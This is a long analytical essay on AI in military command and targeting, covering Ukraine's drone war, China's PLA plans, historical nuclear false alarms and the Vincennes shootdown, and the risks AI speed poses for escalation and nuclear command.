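Ihor Matviyuk, who runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of partly autonomous drones, said in an interview carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He gave no figure for human operators, but his company leaves the final decision to strike to them. He expects automatic targeting to work better against a massive offensive whose vehicles are in the open. Footage of Russia's Lancet drone, which has some automatic target recognition, also showed no attacks on camouflaged targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield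 AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Ukraine's defence ministry is more optimistic. It says neural networks on its mid-range drones identify targets far behind the front and tell decoys from real equipment (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he could never have hit what looked like a tank about 20 km away without AI guidance.

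These accounts are compatible because a fuel truck on a highway is easier to recognise than a gun under a net, and steering towards a target the pilot has already chosen is easier than finding one. Even so, Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often steer the final attack by hand because they hit more often that way. They can adjust the aim when a target is partly hidden and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong thing. They value automatic guidance mainly when the radio link starts to fail.

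Combining different sensors probably counters camouflage better than improving an image classifier alone. The Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision* describes an antenna that picked up a surge of Russian radio traffic. A drone sent to the spot used its thermal camera to find a combat vehicle under trees, and another drone destroyed it within minutes. In another case, satellite sensors detected armoured vehicles that trees had hidden from a drone, according to NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent* reports that sending such images straight to soldiers cut the time to find and hit targets by up to 90 percent, though that figure comes partly from the companies that provide the technology.

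Both sides have also had to work around jamming. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link to jam, and now uses some as relays that extend other drones' range to as much as 60 km. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to its Starlink satellite service. Russian drone crews then had to switch to larger, more conspicuous antennas, which made them easier to find and attack.

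Delta could suffer a similar shock because it runs in the cloud. Andreasen wants the US Army to adopt Delta, but he also wants units to test it with interrupted cloud access, stolen accounts, decoys, duplicate reports and old tracks. China's plans to disrupt an opponent's data make such tests more urgent.

### Did speed give Ukraine the upper hand?

Ukraine did better in 2026. Russian forces advanced almost 10 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025, but only about 3 a day in the same months of 2026, or somewhat more counting areas they had only infiltrated. By November the front was barely moving. Russia's net gain that month was under 20 square kilometres, according to Institute for the Study of War figures cited by Smart and Pfarrer (2026) in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*,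 instead records a net Russian loss in each of the six weeks to 30 November.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Méheut and Konovalova that a faster kill chain makes victory more likely. The timing suggests that speed alone isn't enough. Ukraine had GIS Arta and Delta well before 2026, yet Russia gained an average of 13 square kilometres a day in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War names several causes of the change. Ukraine planned its operations better, which Delta and new corps headquarters made easier. It also hit Russian supply roads and drone crews, had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one, and benefited from Russia's loss of Starlink.

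The institute expects Russia to find countermeasures, so the advantage may not last. *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Russia had begun fitting AI seekers to its cheap Gerbera drones, which could threaten supply lines up to 600 km away. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that each side was ahead in some areas.

### An opponent with no time to adapt

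Ukrainian crews have had much quicker success against NATO forces in exercises. In Estonia in 2025, they destroyed NATO formations in simulated attacks. One Ukrainian officer recalled vehicles appearing on Delta without pause, "like a carnival for us". According to Andreasen, a platoon-sized Ukrainian force stopped an American armoured brigade at a US training centre in Germany. The Americans often saw parts of the battle, but the information moved too slowly through their formation.

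Exercises exaggerate some effects, since participants take risks they would avoid under real fire. Still, the contrast with the actual war supports a limited argument for speed. Fast targeting can overwhelm a force that moves in large groups and waits for distant headquarters to decide. Once that force has learned to scatter, hide and strike back quickly, the same speed mostly makes movement dangerous for both sides.

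In a war between larger powers, the slower side might not have time to learn this. Russia has had years to adapt, and after its early defeats it had the territory and manpower to continue. Ships and air bases also can't disperse as infantry can, so a fast first attack could do lasting damage at sea or in the air. But missiles and aircraft may need an hour or more to cross an ocean theatre, so saving 15 minutes of staff work would matter less there than it does to a gun crew 25 km from its target. Larger powers can also do more damage to each other's satellites and networks.

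Buying the software doesn't give a country all of Ukraine's advantage either. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become Delta's first foreign user, but it won't receive Ukraine's combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). Delta's technology chief expects early foreign users to test the system without relying on it in operations (Allison, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, 2026). They would still have to train crews to work together and let junior commanders decide when to strike. Delegating that decision is easier to justify for a howitzer near the front than for a missile base in a nuclear-armed country, where a local commander's quick decision could widen the war.

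## China's plans for faster command and for attacking an opponent's data

The argument for speed depends on the opponent relying on people to read its data. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is seeking AI tools for fusion and planning to avoid that reliance. It is also preparing to jam, hack, deceive or destroy the systems that make American command fast. Unlike Russia, which had to learn how to survive fast targeting during a war, the PLA can study the problem in peacetime.

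### Attacking the system instead of the army

Chinese planners describe modernisation as a move from mechanisation (modern machinery) through informatisation (networks and data) to "intelligentization", the use of AI and related technologies throughout the force. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2019 that war was shifting from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition", according to a translation in The Washington Times (2019). Defense One (2025) reported that PLA commentators expect AI to combine data from different domains, predict events and adapt to the results, an approach they call "intelligentized operational command".

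The PLA's strong interest in its opponent's data comes from an older idea. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the PLA sees modern war as a clash between "operational systems" rather than armies. *PLA Systems Attack*, a 2026 briefing by Wuthnow, lists five parts of such a system: command, firepower, information warfare, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. In this theory, an enemy whose system stops working "loses the will and ability to resist". For example, an undamaged missile battery is nearly useless if it receives no target tracks.

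Multi-domain precision warfare combines this theory with AI. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), calls it the PLA's core operational concept. Sensors and networks in every domain would feed data to one central command. AI would help that command find weak points in the American system, and forces from all domains would then attack those points together. A US official said in C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) that the attacks could be "kinetic or non-kinetic", such as missiles or malware.

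American command software mostly serves Boyd's aim of shortening one's own decision time, while China's concept of system destruction puts at least as much weight on lengthening the enemy's. Doubling an opponent's decision time gives a side the same relative gain in speed as halving its own.

### What the PLA has asked for

The most detailed evidence on Chinese software comes from public tenders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for software that would "provide automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location", which is the matching problem in the example of the ship in the strait. Others covered tracking ships with several kinds of sensor, finding submarines by sound, and assessing damage from drone images. The PLA also wanted to control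 more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The PLA also requested software that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension and help commanders plan a response. Such a system would be easy to mislead because anyone can publish a false report.

These tenders show which capabilities the PLA wants, but not whether it has them. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues saw no classified documents and couldn't tell which projects had produced working systems.

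In 2025 the PLA turned to language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on these models, and reported that some pilot projects had begun. One request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. If so, an American lead in language models may not give American commanders an equally large lead.

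Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, while planners would need 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. That is 3,600 times as fast. But 20 planners working around the clock for 48 hours would have less than six minutes of one person's time per scenario, so the comparison can't be with careful staff work. People would also need time to check the system's results, as with the US Air Force's planning tools.

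A Chinese company, Landship Information Technology, claimed that its system quickly identifies targets in satellite images and coordinates with radars and aircraft, Taiwan News reported. The claims appeared in a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and tenders. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### What the PLA can do now

China's sensors are much better documented than its software. By the end of 2024 it had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance, 67 of them launched that year, according to the Department of War. Some low-orbit satellites detect and track objects automatically. Land-based over-the-horizon radars can probably find ships and aircraft well out into the western Pacific. The Pentagon thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. To hit moving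 ships at such ranges, China needs to fuse sensor data quickly, as much as the United States does.

Exercises give some evidence that the PLA can direct forces from several services together. In October 2024 one headquarters ran Joint Sword-2024B, a one-day exercise around Taiwan with about 153 aircraft, 14 navy ships and 12 coast guard ships. A drone unit of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, provided surveillance for the first time in an exercise aimed at Taiwan. However, no opponent was firing on the ships or trying to cut off the headquarters' sensor data.

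The Pentagon judged that the AI features shown at China's main air show in November 2024 were either promises about the future or modest functions for narrow tasks. Unmanned systems generally still needed people to fly them remotely, enter fixed targets in advance or give them extensive instructions. The Pentagon also expected the PLA to struggle to assess damage quickly enough to decide on a second strike, because several services would have to coordinate. Its report mostly covers 2024, so the PLA may have fielded better software since.

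In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study published in November, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) reached a similar judgement about targets that nobody has planned for in advance. They interviewed military personnel from six places, including Japan and Taiwan, who had dealt directly with the PLA. They deliberately looked for weaknesses because most studies concentrate on strengths. If they are right, the PLA would be most dangerous in a prepared attack on air bases and ports, and less dangerous against launchers that keep moving. Weakness in finding new targets might not matter much at the start of a war, since US forces struck far more targets on the first day in Iran than on an average day afterwards.

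### A Chinese reading of Maven

On 12 October 2026 the PLA's newspaper published an assessment of Maven by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"). They most admire its data fusion. They write that Maven takes in data from land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum and networks, aligns the reports in time and place, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. In their account, this produces one continuous picture that breaks down the barriers between the services.

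Zhang and Li also credit Maven with screening more than a thousand important targets in Iran and cutting the kill chain to minutes. That is more cautious than the Pentagon's "seconds", but they attribute their account of Maven in combat to foreign media, offer no measurements of their own, and don't mention the school in Minab.

Their list of weaknesses is more useful:

- Heavy jamming, urban cover, camouflage and deception make the software less accurate and misjudgements more likely.
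- Storing secret data in one place creates a security risk.
- In intense fighting, the volume of output may overload commanders and slow their decisions.
- Allies' laws on data make the links between countries fragile.

Zhang and Li say that tests and operations exposed these problems, but they cite none. American sources had already reported most of the problems, so the list may come more from the American press than from Chinese intelligence. Zhang and Li don't recommend attacking these weak points. Still, a PLA planner who believed the article would have reason to build something like Maven and to invest in jammers, decoys and hackers.

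### Two answers to a faster opponent

A slower side can automate command, or make the faster side's data late, missing or false. Automation takes years of work on sensors, formats and training, and at best lets the slower side match its opponent's speed. Attacking data may be quicker, and the benefit grows as the opponent relies more on its networks. The Department of War thinks China probably expects cyber attacks to work especially well against stronger opponents that depend on information technology. The table draws on the department's account of China's capabilities.

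| Method | Effect on the opponent's data | Chinese capability |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Missing or degraded | Many ground-based jammers, and probably work on jammers against radar satellites |
| Cyber attack | Late, missing or altered | Hidden access to US infrastructure, as in the Volt Typhoon campaign |
| Attacks on satellites | Missing | Missiles that can reach low orbits, and lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites |
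| Deception | False | Transmitters that fake satellite-navigation signals |

Probasco and colleagues found PLA tenders for AI that would detect and interfere with satellite communications. They also found one for a defensive system with "network deception", which would lure intruders into fake parts of a network and monitor what they do there.

An opponent can cancel the benefit of AI just by delaying sensor data, without attacking the software. In the earlier example, software shortened a 90-minute sequence to 66 minutes, including a 20-minute wait for a sensor. If the loss of satellites raised that wait to an hour, the sequence would take 106 minutes, longer than it took without AI.

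False data can be worse than missing data. A force that loses its feeds usually notices and can slow down, but a force with a false picture keeps firing. Suppose it strikes r targets an hour and a share f of them are false. Each correct strike is worth G, and each strike on a false target costs L, which includes the wasted missile, the revealed launcher and any harm to civilians:

net gain per hour = r × [(1 − f) × G − f × L]

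Speed raises r, which magnifies any gain or loss. If G is 1 and L is 4, the force breaks even when 20 percent of its targets are false.

| Share of false targets | 6 strikes an hour | 60 strikes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Gain of 3 | Gain of 30 |
| 30 percent | Loss of 3 | Loss of 30 |

The fast force fares worse in this comparison if the slow one uses its extra time to check targets. If both start with 30 percent false targets and checking cuts the slow force's share to 10 percent, the slow force gains 3 an hour while the fast one loses 30. A fast force can avoid this by using some of the time it saves to check targets again with a different kind of sensor. It also needs enough trained people to continue without the software, which is difficult if it has cut its targeting staff to 20.

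Deceiving a well-equipped opponent is hard. A decoy has to look right to radar, cameras and radio receivers at once, and keep doing so as the opponent learns. The United States has been launching hundreds of satellites, so destroying a few would achieve little, and destroying many could create debris that threatens China's own satellites. Hidden access to a network is useless once the defender finds and closes it. During Joint Sword-2024B, China reportedly used cyber operations but didn't get into the Taiwanese military's systems.

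Such attacks would be most useful at the start of a war, and texts linked to the PLA recommend degrading an enemy's command systems and sensors early. American planners have similar ideas. Jones and colleagues want the United States to attack PLA networks in wartime with cyber, electronic and long-range weapons. If each side expects to lose its sensors and networks unless it strikes first, a crisis is more likely to become a war. The two governments have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't rule out attacks on each other's satellites.

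### Inexperience, false reports and central control

Chinese leaders know that their forces haven't fought in decades, according to the Department of War. The PLA therefore has few recent combat records to train or test AI systems. It relies instead on exercises, simulations and units that imitate American forces. These are useful, but a simulation that misrepresents American tactics will favour plans that work only against that imagined opponent.

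Even the PLA's data about its own forces may be unreliable. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then one of its most senior officers, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the leadership. A year later he was reportedly detained in a corruption investigation. Jones and colleagues also describe falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. If a brigade reports 100 working missiles but has only 70, planning software will propose attacks that the brigade can't carry out, even if the software has accurate data on the enemy.

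Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doubts its officers' judgement. But officers with poor judgement will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. Chinese scholars often point out that network security is hard to guarantee in war, which gives commanders another reason to doubt the software's output.

The Communist Party's insistence on control may limit the speed of command more than any of this. Multi-domain precision warfare depends on centralised command, and a political commissar shares authority with the military commander. Party leaders see this system as a strength because it keeps the army loyal. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement in combat and discourage subordinates from making quick decisions. Recent purges of many senior commanders have probably made officers more cautious.

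Software can speed up a central headquarters only until its leaders become the slowest step. Ten local headquarters with the same authority could make about ten times as many decisions an hour. Much of Ukraine's gain in speed came from letting local commanders decide, which the Chinese Communist Party may be unwilling to copy. A central headquarters is also easier to cut off. If its links fail, units without authority to act may wait for orders that never arrive, while units used to deciding for themselves can carry on using their own sensors.

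## Alarms and errors with minutes to decide: 1979, 1983 and 1988

When a warning leaves only minutes to act, people have little time to check the data behind it. In 1979 American officers rejected a false report of a nuclear attack, and in 1983 a Soviet officer did the same. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner despite having correct data on it. None of these cases involved machine learning, but in each one computers had processed the sensor data before anyone judged them.

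| | November 1979 | September 1983 | July 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | NORAD, Colorado | Serpukhov-15, near Moscow | USS Vincennes, Strait of Hormuz |
| Time | 8 minutes until staff ruled out an attack | A few minutes | 7 minutes, of which the captain had under 4 |
| Computers showed | A mass missile attack | Five missile launches | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| Second source | Satellites and radars saw no missiles | Ground radars saw no missiles | Another ship also saw a climbing aircraft |
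| Who judged | NORAD's command staff | The duty officer | The captain |
| Result | Alert cancelled | Alarm reported as false | Airliner shot down, some 290 dead |

### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. A simulation for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live warning display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard.

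The false data went out for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Staff could check the display against satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which track the missile itself. One fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither showed an attack. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough for staff to doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

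Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, told a more dramatic version. In it, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But PBS puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have confused it with an alarm on 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m.

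After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force built a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulated attacks away from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### Twos instead of zeros

The alarm of June 1980 had a simpler cause. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. SAC's bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

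Staff decided within minutes that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated, gives three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. The satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to each command post as well as through NORAD, so officers could compare the original data with the processed version.

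Before the incident, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare the two versions first. This slowed the response slightly but made it much harder for one faulty component to set off an alert. A software fix didn't immediately recognise the fault when it returned on 6 June, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

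Doubtful warnings were routine. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went to a higher level, and none was an attack. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the data as false.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, according to the National Security Archive. He argues that officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. On 15 March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to threaten the United States. If those launches had coincided with the simulated attack, the satellites would have shown real missiles.

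### Five missiles in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. In later interviews, Petrov said that the computers gave the alarm the highest reliability rating. He had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to assess the alarm and pass it on, and he told his superiors that it was false.

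Most of the story comes from his own account. He said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles would have taken several minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

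Petrov reasoned well, but he was also lucky that the fault showed so few missiles. If it had shown 1,400, as in Colorado, the number would have been a reason to believe the alarm. The political climate also made an attack easier to believe. From 1981, the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, that the National Security Archive (2018) published. An officer who expected an attack might have reported the launches as real. Petrov's superiors could still have waited for the radars, so nobody can know whether his judgement prevented a war.

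### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which tracked many aircraft at once and combined radar with other data. The captain, William Rogers, shot the airliner down with two missiles.

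The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events almost second by second. The crew had the aircraft on radar for 7 minutes 5 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Nearly half that time had passed before he learned of a possible threat, which left him about 3 minutes 40 seconds to decide. The aircraft was coming a nautical mile closer about every nine seconds.

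Aegis recorded throughout that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. The first serious mistake was matching the airliner with a military code. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but his equipment kept monitoring transponder replies near the airport after the airliner had left. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed this code to the airliner, though the ship's main computer never did. Iranian F-14 fighters used that code, so he announced an F-14.

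About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Three others also thought it was descending. Medical experts suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the petty officer to distort the data unconsciously, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment".

Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, offers another explanation in *The Fog of War*. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but the computer then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using for it. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474. By then that number belonged to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer he got accurately described that jet instead of the airliner.

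The investigators found no mix-up in the tracks the ships shared, but they had checked whether two aircraft carried the number 4131 and had not done the same for 4474. Their timeline gives Cox some support, because it shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, about 60 knots above its true speed.

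The large displays in front of Rogers didn't show the altitude, so the crew had to read it from small text screens and compare each number with the last. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had such a screen but didn't check it, and later testified that he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably hadn't decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more convincing, because Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off when the aircraft wasn't using a fighter's radar, so he was still open to evidence that it was harmless.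 Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone.

Commander David Carlson, on the Sides 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly judged it to be an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had. On the Vincennes, an officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor checked the flight timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late and the airport was in another time zone.

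Rogers created some of the time pressure himself. According to Cox, he had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Crowe blamed Iran most for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Neither point changes what Rogers could have learned in his last minute, but he would have had more time if he had stayed further away.

### What AI fusion might change

Automation would have helped most on the Vincennes, where the crew reached the wrong conclusions despite correct data from the computer. Simple software could have displayed a word such as "climbing" beside the track. Fusion software could also have rejected the military code because it came from the airport, matched the aircraft to a late departure in the timetable, and requested an assessment from the Sides. All this was possible in the first three minutes, before Rogers had heard of the aircraft.

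In 1979, software could have compared the attack display with the original satellite and radar data within seconds. Missing detections are also evidence, because a display that shows 1,400 missiles leaving their silos is almost certainly wrong if no satellite detects any heat.

However, fusion could have made the alarm of June 1980 more convincing. Officers became suspicious partly because SAC and the Pentagon had different numbers. Software designed to resolve contradictions and give every commander the same picture might have chosen one number and removed that clue. Fusion could also make silence like Carlson's more likely. If two ships display the same fused track, the second captain may have no separate picture on which to base an objection, or may trust the shared one over his own.

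No country has ever recorded a mass nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a machine-learning model largely on simulations. The false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation, and a model trained on similar ones might have rated it as almost certainly real. A system can also mistake simulated targets for real ones later in the warning process, as happened during a radar test in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). Officers had good reason to disregard that result because the radar was not yet in service.

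Speed creates another risk. NORAD's staff needed eight minutes to rule out an attack. If software had alerted the president after two, he would have spent the next six considering retaliation for an attack that didn't exist. The software could have used those two minutes to check its sources, but only if its designers had put the check before the alert.

Advocates can answer that delay is dangerous when the attack is real. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take roughly 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy the command posts. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing false data might mishandle a real attack that followed. Software that found the faulty chip in seconds would have left officers more time to respond to such an attack.

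The change at SAC in 1980 suggests that officers could use a fused picture with less risk if they also kept direct feeds from at least two kinds of sensor on separate screens and compared them before acting. Another approach is to give leaders more time to decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that plans to launch while under attack had weakened the safeguards against false alarms. If a country can retaliate after an attack, its leaders can wait for proof, though they may lose the missiles they did not launch.

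### Human control of nuclear weapons

One of the five lines of effort in JADC2, the American strategy to connect forces across all domains, is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). This doesn't give software the decision to launch. More connections could help an order get through after an attack and give warning staff more sensors to compare, but they could also carry false data from a conventional battle into nuclear warning centres. If conventional and nuclear forces share a network, an attack on the network could look like the start of a nuclear war, even if the attacker only wanted to slow the conventional forces.

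In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and set up no inspections. A month later, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from several nuclear-armed states.

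The Chinese-American statement covers the decision but little of what comes before it, so both countries could still use AI to detect launches, judge whether they are real, predict the targets and recommend a response. A president with three to seven minutes would have little besides the AI's assessment to go on. Rogers turned the firing key himself, so a rule that a person must decide would not have saved Flight 655.

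Even a largely automatic system can satisfy such a rule. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which could start a nuclear strike if, for example, nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a bunker would then have launched rockets that sent firing orders to the missiles, but they would have had little to decide. Perimeter did have one advantage over a system that relies on warnings alone, because sunlight on clouds cannot be mistaken for a nuclear explosion.

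A complete ban on AI in early warning would also rule out useful checks, such as software that recognises reflected sunlight. A narrower agreement could require officers to confirm every alert with two kinds of sensor, using data the AI has not altered, before the alert reaches a president.

Any such promise would be hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable test for AI. An inspector in a warning centre could see officers at their desks, but not how much the software had shaped what was on their screens. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, New START, expired in February 2026, so the two countries would have to build new inspections without its framework.

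Governments could more easily agree to tell each other about false alarms. After American newspapers reported the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that America's top leaders had not known of the warning at the time. The US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

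## Does faster information shorten a crisis? Wargames, experiments and India and Pakistan in 2025

The officers who judged the alarms of 1979 and 1983 had only minutes because missiles fly fast. In most crises between states, leaders move forces, watch how the other side responds, and have hours or days to choose the next step. Faster information might help them use that time well, or it might lead them to believe that they can't wait.

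### How speed could make a crisis worse

Edward Geist of RAND warned in an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018) that people may think they will lose if they hesitate. Leaders who believe this about a fast war have a reason to start it, even if they are wrong. Experts at RAND workshops in 2017 concluded that an opponent's perception of an AI system matters as much as what the system can do. When American officials announce that targeting takes seconds, a Chinese planner may prepare for an attack that fast, whether or not Maven makes one possible.

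James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment says in Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) that if AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government afraid of losing before its leaders can meet might plan to launch on warning or give local commanders advance authority to launch.

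Speed also leaves less time to interpret what the other side is doing. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear arms control, gave Keating the example of a conventional American missile fired at China from far away. If it failed, battle-management software might reassign the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This would be efficient, but the Chinese would have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack was nuclear. Mediators would struggle too, because a foreign minister still needs hours to reach both capitals and get an answer. If the two sides exchange strikes every hour, each proposal is out of date when it arrives.

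The remaining worry is that militaries will delegate decisions to software. In May 2010 American share prices fell by almost 9 percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered in less than an hour. Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, fears a "flash war" in which military systems react to one another in the same way. Johnson uses fictional scenarios in *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* to show how AI-enabled weapons might turn a clash in the Taiwan Strait into a nuclear exchange. The scenarios can help planners understand such an escalation, but they don't show how likely it is. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, P. W. Singer thinks leaders are very unlikely to let software launch nuclear weapons. He worries more that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed will lead people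 to choose war themselves.

### How speed could calm one

Horowitz also sets out the opposing case. If software detects a launch sooner, it can "buy back time" for the people who have to respond, who are then more likely to reason carefully than to act on a first impression. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that leaders could use the extra time to de-escalate.

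Clearer information can also remove false fears. A leader who sees that the other side's tanks are still in their barracks has less reason to order an attack. However, the same sensors might find the mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate, which would give that country a reason to fire them early. Horowitz doubts that AI will make a disarming strike on these launchers practical, because they can move while the attacking weapons are on their way. An attacker would also struggle to destroy every launcher. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all 20 only 36 percent of the time.

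CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that the balance of AI capability between two countries is unlikely to change how they see the risk of escalation, but that gaps in what they know about each other's algorithms might.

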